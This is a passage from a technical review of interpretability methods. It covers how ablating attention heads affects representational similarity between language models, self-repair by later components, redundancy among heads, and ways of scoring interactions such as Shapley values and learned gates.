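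Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, came closer by removing directions instead of heads. They compared vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, kept only the directions along which each model's representations varied most, and recomputed neighbour overlap. Keeping enough directions to account for 40% of the variance preserved or slightly raised the overlap for most models. About 100 dimensions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, captured most of the overlap, but it collapsed when the researchers kept very few.

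This result fits the first row of the table of removals, where similarity rises because one model loses content that the other lacks. Like other changes to finished representations, the compression does not show which heads write the shared directions. But researchers could use it to rank heads by how much they write to the roughly 100 directions that matter, then test whether removing the top ones lowers the overlap.

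Two language models would be a better first pair to test than a language model and a vision model. In the same study, the highest overlap between DINOv3, a vision model, and Qwen3-8B was 0.143, while Qwen3-8B and a language model for text search reached about 0.5 in many layers. Chance overlap is near 0.01, so the overlap between the two language models has much more room to fall measurably.

The models that Bali and colleagues trained would be even more convenient, since the weights are public and there are up to 50 versions of each design. Researchers could remove a set of heads from one version and compute CKA with all the others, which would show whether the effect depends on which model is used for comparison. Bali and colleagues removed single heads, but they measured only how much worse the model predicted text. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations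 were small and noisy. The missing step is to compare the residual stream with those of the other versions after each removal.

Another approach is to move a representation from one model to another. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's internal state into another's, inserted the translated state while the second model was writing, and tested whether the resulting text resembled the question that had produced the state. It did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question (*p* = 0.047 after correction). The method never worked for the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver, although the translated states matched Mistral-7B's own states about as well as they had matched Phi-3-mini's.

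The positive result is fragile because it rests on seven successes. Each question was attempted three times, so these successes could come from as few as three questions. The failures do not show that the models lack a usable shared representation, since inserting one vector at one position may be too weak an intervention.

### Changing the training instead of the finished model

Changing the training tests what makes models converge in the first place. An early example of the approach is the modified architecture that Olsson and colleagues used to study in-context learning. It gives each head a learned number α that mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

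$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ turns α into a weight between 0 and 1. This lets a head match a token by the token before it, without help from a previous-token head. One-layer models normally don't develop much in-context learning, but they did with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier.

The experiment measured in-context learning, not similarity, but the same approach would also test convergence. If induction heads make models more alike, pairs of modified models should become more similar earlier in training than pairs of ordinary models. One-layer models would provide a further test, because they can form induction heads only with the modification.

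Comparing separately trained models requires several models per condition, since random seeds alone can make two models differ. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) computes CKA between all pairs of seeds within each training condition, separately for attention and feed-forward outputs. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares small transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. It uses eight seeds and includes same-architecture pairs as a baseline. Without that baseline, a low score between a transformer and a recurrent network would be hard to interpret, because two transformers might be no more alike.

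Researchers can also change the data or the task. According to *Convergence Without Understanding*, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that overlap in datasets and in tasks makes models more similar. This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because large models train on much of the same internet text, and their similarity may come partly from that shared text rather than from each model arriving at the same representation of the world. Separating the effects of data and task requires pairs of models that learn the same task from different examples, and pairs that learn different tasks from the same examples.

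A change in training can strengthen a component without making the model depend on it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added snippets to ordinary training text, each a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Models with up to a billion parameters developed more active induction heads but did not consistently get better at learning from examples in the prompt.

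Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The models trained only on ordinary text lost the largest share of their performance, so they relied more on these heads even though the heads were less active than in the other models. If a similar change in training made models more alike, researchers would still have to remove the heads from the trained models to find out whether the similarity depends on those heads.

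An experiment that blocks a component halfway through training may start too late to show whether the component helped create the similarity between models. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025) tracked dozens of vision models and found that nearly all of their eventual similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. Language models may behave differently. The paper attributes the early similarity to input statistics and architecture, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge because they have to solve many tasks, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

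## When other components compensate for the removed one

Removing a head changes the input of every later component, and some later components then change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important head look unimportant. If the similarity score does not change after a head is removed, the head may have contributed little, or other components may have compensated for its removal.

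### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) distinguishes two measures of what a component does. The total effect is the change in the outcome when researchers alter the component and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when they alter the component but hold all others at their outputs from the intact model, so that only the component's own contribution is lost.

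Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

The logit is the model's score for the correct next token, and DE is the part of that score that the head contributes directly. In the paper's example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network restores 0.3 of the 0.5.

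The result can also be negative for a helpful head, when later components that relied on the head work less well without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can happen at the same time in different components, and the formula gives only their net effect.

### How researchers found it

The first clear case came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used to compare ablation methods. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with their averages over similar sentences about other people. To their surprise, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong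 names shrank by only 5%.

They then picked out the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal, the backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these closely resembled the original name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two copied the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same circuit again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, a somewhat larger drop of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the gap shrank by another 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups causes part of the recovery. But the backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably responded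 when the backups were held fixed.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer's attention output at a time by resampling. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output made layer 20's attention contribute more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how strongly later layers compensated.

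Factual prompts and whole layers are special cases, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used ordinary text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Other components partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount of this self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head raised the correct token's score. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

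### How the repair works

Backup heads are the most intuitive mechanism of compensation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier part of the network signals that a name has to be copied, and that the name movers both copy the name and cancel the signal, so the backup heads in later layers do nothing. Without the name movers, the signal remains and the backups copy the name instead. Consistent with this, the backups began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

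Other components compensate by no longer opposing a signal. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a head in GPT-2 small that works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

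In the sentence about Mary and John, this head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head lowers the score less. This head and a similar one account for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

Feed-forward neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 although the head's direct effect is 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for 10% or more of the direct effect. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most strongly on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so freezing a fixed handful of neurons would miss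 most of this compensation.

The last mechanism needs no change in any head or neuron. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor *S′* is smaller and everything that remains is amplified:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

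If the correct token has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in length therefore offsets 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

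The result depends on how the head is removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream became shorter on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, followed only by the final normalisation, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score. Both heads were chosen because they show the effect well, but they are a further reason to prefer mean ablation or resampling to zero ablation.

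### A response to damage or an opposition that was always there

In suppression and anti-erasure, no component starts doing a new job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured how much other units in the network contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

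$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope γ means that the unit's contribution falls as the signal grows. A unit with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5, for example, contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.25 when the signal is at half strength and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Comparing only the intact and ablated models would suggest that a dormant backup had switched on, although the unit's own contribution and slope never changed.

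Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at half-strength signals that the researchers had not used for fitting, with an R² of 0.65–0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, such a line fit seven of the ten heads they could test, and all seven slopes were negative.

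This account is convincing for the task they studied, but it is too early to treat it as the general explanation of self-repair. The main experiment covers one task and one token position, and the researchers selected units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two estimates need not conflict, because replacing a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite answer does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

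Components also commonly counteract each other outside such tasks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart did not.

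They then scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. The stronger they made it, the more the next layer opposed it. When they removed it completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the network. They caution that this reversal could come from a separate repair mechanism. The cancellation was absent in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so cancellation cannot explain every case of self-repair.

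This result may matter more than the others for studies of similarity, because it concerns the vectors rather than the next-token scores. It is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, where researchers often look for shared representations.

### Why models repair themselves without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing. But the Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without it. Dropout might strengthen self-repair, but self-repair can develop without it.

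The mechanisms suggest that self-repair is better explained as a side effect of what the intact model already does. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text by correcting overconfident copying, so training would favour it even if no component ever failed. Repair through normalisation follows from the arithmetic. The cancellation between neighbouring layers also develops during ordinary training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear after 21%.

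Other explanations are more speculative. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would act as a kind of natural dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour the view that each layer improves on a running guess at the answer, so a later layer can make an improvement that an earlier one failed to make. Further training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover in GPT-2 small grew as the model trained on the name task.

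Rushing and Nanda mention that other components do not seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are removed, though they describe this as anecdotal. This lack of compensation would fit the word-grid experiment, where removing previous-token heads broke up the grid.

### Self-repair of a similarity score

Most of this research measures the score of the next token. The important question for representational similarity is whether a network also restores the missing features, meaning the information the removed layer would have supplied to later layers. McGrath and colleagues left this question open.

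*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers some indirect evidence of compensation. It added a vector to the residual stream and compared the result with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1 over the following layers. Later layers could cause this just by adding more content, which dilutes the disturbance, but the part of the disturbance along the added vector also shrank, which suggests that the network counteracted it. It is less clear whether a network compensates as readily for a removed component.

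The same definitions apply to a similarity score *S*. Researchers need to measure *S* under three conditions: with the model intact, with the head removed and later components frozen, and with the head removed and later components free. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a baseline of 0.30 throughout.

| Condition | Similarity | Above baseline | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.50 | 100% |
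| Head removed, later components frozen | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Head removed, later components free | 0.72 | 0.42 | 84% |

The direct loss is 0.40 and the total loss only 0.08, so self-repair is 0.32, or 80% of the direct loss. The network can do without the head, since 84% of the similarity remains after its removal, but in the intact model the head's output supports most of the similarity. Reporting only the last row would hide the head's direct contribution.

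The baseline similarity between unrelated inputs needs to be measured in each condition. If it were 0.60 in the last row instead of 0.30, only 0.12 would remain above the baseline, about the same as with later components frozen. Almost all of the apparent repair would then be a general rise in similarity.

### Why rescaling affects some measures and not others

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so rescaling alone can restore part of a token's score but not lost cosine similarity. If researchers subtract the average vector first, as they usually should, rescaling each input by a different amount can restore cosine similarity, because it also moves the average.

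CKA is unaffected by a change of scale only if the change is the same for every input. Suppose one model represents three inputs by the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and another by 1, 2 and 6. When each input is represented by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation, which is 25/28, or 0.89, in this example. Doubling all three of the second model's numbers leaves CKA at 0.89, but halving only the 6 raises it to 1. Normalisation divides each input's vector by its own length, so it can rescale inputs by different amounts and thereby raise or lower CKA, even if no head or neuron has compensated.

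The easiest precaution is to measure similarity in the residual stream before the final normalisation. This does not remove the effect entirely, because attention and feed-forward blocks also normalise their inputs. If removing a component shortens the residual vector, later blocks receive the remaining signals at greater strength and may produce different outputs, which can change even the cosine similarity. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by reusing the normalisation divisors from the intact run. The known backup heads still kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation was not the main reason for the increase.

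### How to test for repair

A useful first step is to plot similarity at every layer, starting just after the removed component, where the drop shows the direct loss. If the curve then moves back towards that of the intact model, later layers may be compensating for the removal, or they may be adding shared information that they would have added anyway.

Freezing separates the two. Researchers run the intact model on each input and record the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward blocks. They then remove the head and overwrite those outputs with the recordings. In most models this amounts to a subtraction. If $x_i$ is the intact residual stream for input *i* at the read-out point, $r_i$ the head's output there and $\tilde r_i$ its replacement, the frozen stream is

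$$x_i^{\text{frozen}}=x_i-W_O^{h}\,(r_i-\tilde r_i)$$

The frozen score includes everything the later layers normally add, so self-repair is the difference between the free and frozen scores at the same layer. If the free score rises from 0.40 just after the cut to 0.72 near the end, but the frozen score near the end is 0.70, repair accounts for only 0.02. In the experiment with abstract patterns, the unchanged cross-format score came from a run with all later components free, so repair could have contributed to it.

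Freezing misses the removed head's effects through later components, because their recorded outputs still contain whatever they had taken from that head. The subtraction also covers only what the head writes at the read-out position. If a head works at an earlier token and other heads carry its results to the last token, freezing everything makes the first head look irrelevant. The free score can then be lower than the frozen one, which would make the self-repair estimate negative. In such cases it is better to freeze only the suspected backups and let everything else respond.

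Those backups are hard to find by removing heads one at a time from the intact model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of patching a component also includes its interactions with others. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, components that matter only under certain conditions looked either irrelevant or too important. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. They apply this to the model's predictions, but a version for similarity is simple. With *C* for the removed head and *u* for a candidate,

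$$g(u)=\big[S(M\setminus C)-S(M\setminus\{C,u\})\big]-\big[S(M)-S(M\setminus u)\big]$$

In the invented example, removing the head alone lowers similarity from 0.80 to 0.72. Suppose removing a group of suspected backups alone lowers it to 0.76, and removing them together with the head lowers it to 0.45. Removing the backups then lowers similarity by 0.04 when the head is present and by 0.27 when it is missing, so their importance grows by 0.23. The joint loss of 0.35 is almost three times the sum of the separate losses, 0.12. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found a joint loss 1.9 times the sum.

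A joint loss this large could also come from redundancy that existed before any removal. Freezing the backups helps distinguish this redundancy from compensation, because it blocks their response to the removal but keeps their usual contribution. If the score stays at 0.72, their usual contribution was enough, but if it drops, their response mattered.

As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. They kept 16 sets and repeated the ranking after removing each one. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time after the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time after the matched sets were removed, which is slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

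The ranking was much less reliable on a wider range of tasks. It agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose candidate components, which researchers should then test by freezing or removing them on new data.

Repair can also happen within a head when researchers block its attention to a token instead of removing the head. Blocking a token shifts the head's attention to other tokens, and if one of them carries the same information, the head's output may barely change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

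### When an effect fades in later layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, give an example of an effect on representations that disappears with depth. They studied how models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For 504 sentence pairs, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the ambiguous word. They then tested the similarity between models and people by calculating how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

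Researchers looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, and disabled them by setting their query and key matrices to zero. As controls, they disabled other heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, disabling two such heads clearly reduced the match with human ratings. In Pythia-410M, disabling six heads had a much smaller effect, which was strongest in the first 12 of its 24 layers. In the last layers of the fully trained model, the effect was no different from that of disabling the control heads.

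This may be self-repair, but other explanations are at least as plausible. All six heads were in the first six layers, and many later heads can also attend to the clarifying word. For example, if the disabled heads normally supply half of the relevant information at layer 6, and later layers add four times the total at that point, the disabled heads would account for only a tenth of the final information, even if no other component changed its behaviour.

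The effect was also tiny. Averaged over layers, disabling the six heads lowered R² by about 0.001 more than disabling the controls did, so a complete loss of the effect would be hard to distinguish from noise. The method probably left each head partly working, because a head without queries and keys spreads its attention roughly evenly and still picks up some information from "marinated". Different sets of distances can predict the ratings equally well, so the vectors may not have recovered even if R² is equal.

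Rivière and Trott suggest that the heads in the larger model overlap in function, and they do not claim to have shown self-repair. They let all later components respond to the removal, so their data cannot show whether self-repair occurred. Repeating the experiment with later components frozen would help. If the effect still faded, later layers would merely be diluting it. If it persisted with those components frozen but vanished when they could respond, that would be good evidence of self-repair.

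## When the work is spread over many components

Removing a head can leave similarity unchanged even if no other component changes in response, because another head may already write the same information to the residual stream. Unlike self-repair, this redundancy exists before the head is removed.

### Two heads in parallel and in series

The table shows three ways in which heads A and B could produce a similarity of 1.

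| Heads present | Either is enough | The model needs both | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either head is enough on its own, only removing both lowers the similarity, so testing heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If the model needs both, as when a previous-token head feeds an induction head, removing either one lowers the similarity by 1, which is the pair's entire effect. Adding the two losses gives 2 and counts that effect twice, because both removals disable the same circuit.

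*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives an example of the parallel case in a tiny transformer with two heads, *x* and *y*, which each write 1. The model's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*), where a feed-forward neuron computes the maximum. The neuron outputs 0 unless both heads are removed. Removing one head therefore changes no later component, so freezing the later components, which is the test for self-repair, would make no difference. None of the paper's three automated search methods identified both heads.

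Researchers can also start with both heads removed and put one back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that restoring either head recovers the behavior if one is enough, but has no effect if the model needs both. Restoring one head at a time therefore finds parallel heads that removal misses, but only removal finds every head in a chain.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested attention heads both by removing them one at a time and by running them alone. They used a small two-layer model that had learned to match pictures to labels shown earlier in the sequence. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other hardly changed it. Yet with the other seven off, the strongest head reached 98% accuracy, and several of the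 others also did well alone. Singh and colleagues warn that relying only on removal can lead researchers to dismiss components that do perform a function.

Singh and colleagues describe these heads as additive, which fits the third column better than the first. Additive heads can look interchangeable when measured by accuracy, because if each head raises the right label's score, that label can still have the highest score until most of the heads are removed.

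### Four heads that retrieve a code word

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* compared removing components one at a time with removing them together in a model with 51 million parameters. The model had learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text when asked for it. Four of the 16 heads in its first layer attended to the code word much more than the rest did. The table shows what happened when the outputs of these heads were set to zero.

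| Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The accuracy drops from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, but removing all four together lowers accuracy by 0.692, almost twice as much. General damage is unlikely to explain the gap, because removing the matched set did not lower accuracy. The heads also cannot form a chain, because they are in the same layer and do not receive each other's output. Redundancy is the most natural explanation, since all four attend to the code word. However, later layers could still respond to the removal, so self-repair may have contributed. Measuring accuracy may also exaggerate the gap, for the same reason as in the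 picture-matching model.

The paper concludes that none of the four heads is sufficient alone, but removing one head at a time tests only whether that head is necessary. Testing sufficiency would require removing three heads and keeping the fourth. The experiment also didn't test removing two or three heads together, so it does not show that all four must be removed for the full effect.

The same architecture trained from another random seed gave a different pattern. Its accuracy was 0.526 at the time of the test. Removing four heads in its last two layers lowered accuracy by 0.253, and removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of its first layer lowered it by 0.275. According to the paper, the late heads do the same retrieval work as the early ones. But if either set could fully replace the other, removing only one would lower accuracy very little, and these two losses add up to about the model's entire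 accuracy. Each set may contribute half, or the early heads may feed the late ones. Removing both sets together would help to distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would fall to almost zero in the first case but only to about 0.25 in the second.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Whether the effects of removing groups of heads separately add up to more or less than the effect of removing them all together can depend on how researchers group the heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used the weights of GPT-2 small to find a community of 30 heads that are well placed to pass information to each other. It then replaced their outputs with averages and measured how much of the benefit of seeing a random sequence a second time disappeared.

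| Heads removed | Number | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| The previous-token head and the other heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

If the community is divided into three parts and each is removed separately, the losses add up to 76.2%, which is less than the loss from removing the whole community at once. With two parts, they add up to 133.7%, which is more. The paper treats the first result as a sign of redundancy, and the truth table can explain both. Removing the previous-token head and the 24 other heads separately causes losses that total 15.4%, but removing them together causes a loss of 72.9%, so they can probably substitute for one another. The induction heads need the information that such heads supply, so the two groups in the two-part division work in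 sequence, and their losses overlap.

Removing the five clearest induction heads reduced the benefit by between 3.6% and 63.7% in the six models tested, but some of those heads were outside the community. The next table includes only the heads inside it, so that the parts add up to the total.

| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads alone | The rest alone | Sum | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
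| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 133.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 1.0% | 102.0% | 103.0% | 108.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 18.5% | 92.1% | 110.6% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 35.7% | 96.9% | 132.6% | 97.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated sequence worse than the original. In three of the five models, the losses from separate removals add up to more than the loss from removing everything together. In GPT-2 medium, the induction heads seem nearly irrelevant when removed alone, but removing them after the rest increases the loss by another 18 points. The sixth model, GPT-Neo, is uninformative because removing random heads from the same layers eliminated 97.1% of its benefit from repetition.

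Redundancy also makes it harder to choose controls. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a layer-matched control set had to include 222 of the community's heads. Removing that set destroyed 90.5% of the benefit. Because half of the control came from the community, this result does not show that removing any heads from those layers would have the same effect. Removing a set of the same size drawn entirely from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but that set did not match the community's depth. One solution is to test a random subset of the community, small enough to leave enough outside heads in every layer for a matched control.

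### Scoring interactions

The growth in importance that researchers use to find backup heads can also score the interaction between any two heads. With ℓ(*C*) for the similarity lost when researchers remove a set *C*, it equals the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses:

$$I(A,B)=\ell(\{A,B\})-\ell(\{A\})-\ell(\{B\})$$

In the truth table, this is 1 if either head is enough, −1 if the model needs both, and 0 if each adds half.

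Researchers disagree about what to call the two signs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* calls an excess over the sum "redundancy", whereas *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, calls a shortfall "redundancy". The second usage makes sense when researchers add components to an empty network, because two interchangeable heads together contribute no more than either does alone. The sign reverses when they remove components from an intact network. Writing "excess" or "shortfall" and giving the formula is clearer.

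Labeling heads "redundant" can affect the conclusion. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) removed each of the 15 possible pairs of six heads from a transformer that classifies particle jets. For two heads in the same layer, the performance losses from removing each one separately added up to 2.244, but removing both together caused a loss of only 0.732. The paper calls these heads redundant. But removing at least one of them alone must have caused a larger loss than removing both, which would not happen if they were interchangeable. They also cannot form a chain, because heads in the same layer do not feed into each other. A more likely explanation is that later layers balance or compare the two outputs, so removing one head upsets the balance and removing the other partly restores it.

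Similarity scores can also create apparent interactions between heads. Suppose model 1 represents each input by *p* + *q* + *u*, where one head supplies *p* and another supplies *q*, and model 2 represents it by *p* + *q*. The parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance. CKA is 0.67 for the intact models, 0.25 after removing one head and 0 after removing both. The losses from removing each head alone add up to 0.83, more than the 0.67 lost by removing both. With the plain correlation, which is the square root of CKA here, the separate losses add up to 0.63 and the joint loss is 0.82. The interaction changes sign even though the heads add their outputs in both cases. A moderate interaction may therefore be an artefact of the scale, but if removing each head alone doesn't change the similarity and removing both lowers it a lot, no change of scale can explain the interaction.

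Testing pairs is not always enough. If any one of three heads is sufficient, removing one or two of them has no effect, and only removing all three reveals their role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. The four code-word heads have 11 such terms (six pairs, four triples and one set of four), which add up to 0.326. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, even before counting larger subsets, so an exhaustive search is infeasible. Grouping heads by function and testing the groups is more realistic.

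### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint effect among the components. Suppose researchers test a set *N* of *n* heads. Let *v*(*C*) be the similarity when only the heads in *C* are present from this set and the rest of the network is intact. The Shapley value of head *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

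Researchers add the heads in every possible order, record how much similarity head *i* adds each time, and take the average as its value. The values of all the heads sum to the similarity lost by removing the whole set.

With only two groups, a group's value is the average of the drop from removing it first and the drop from removing it second. In GPT-2 small, removing the five induction heads causes a drop of 60.8 points when they are removed first and 94.7 − 72.9 = 21.8 points when they are removed second, so their value is 41.3. The other 25 heads have a value of 53.4, and the two values add up to 94.7, the drop from removing both groups.

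Exact values require measuring all 2ⁿ combinations of n heads, which is 16 for four heads, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for 30. Researchers can instead estimate the values by averaging over a random sample of orders. Sampling 200 orders of 30 heads takes about 6,000 runs over the data.

Shapley values divide the effect fairly among the heads but do not show how the heads work together. In all three columns of the truth table, A and B each get a value of 0.5. Shapley values are also averages, so they can hide large effects of opposite sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads from GPT-2 small in a name-completion task and measured how much the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the gap by about 4.8, and removing the other 118 reduced it by 1.4, but removing all 144 reduced it by only 3.7. Once the circuit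 was gone, removing the other heads therefore increased the gap by 1.1. As a group, those 118 heads have a Shapley value of only 0.18, although removing them has a considerable effect both with and without the circuit.

Extending Shapley values to pairs raises a further problem. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, study an outcome that depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Some pair scores are zero and miss the three-way effect, while others spread it over the pairs, giving each a score of ¼ or −¼ although no pair has an effect without the third input. They instead describe each component with three numbers, based on how much it adds to every possible combination of the others:

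- uniqueness is the smallest gain
- redundancy is the gain when the component is added to nothing, minus the smallest gain
- synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain when it is added to nothing.

For the truth table, this gives each head a redundancy of 1 if either head alone is enough, a synergy of 1 if the model needs both, and a uniqueness of 0.5 if each adds half. These numbers distinguish cases that Shapley values treat alike, but computing them still requires testing every combination. They also depend on the smallest and largest of many measurements, so noise can easily inflate redundancy and synergy.

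### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid testing combinations one by one. They multiply each head's output by a gate *G* between 0 and 1, just before the output projection, and train all the gates together while the model's weights stay fixed. The gates minimise

$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

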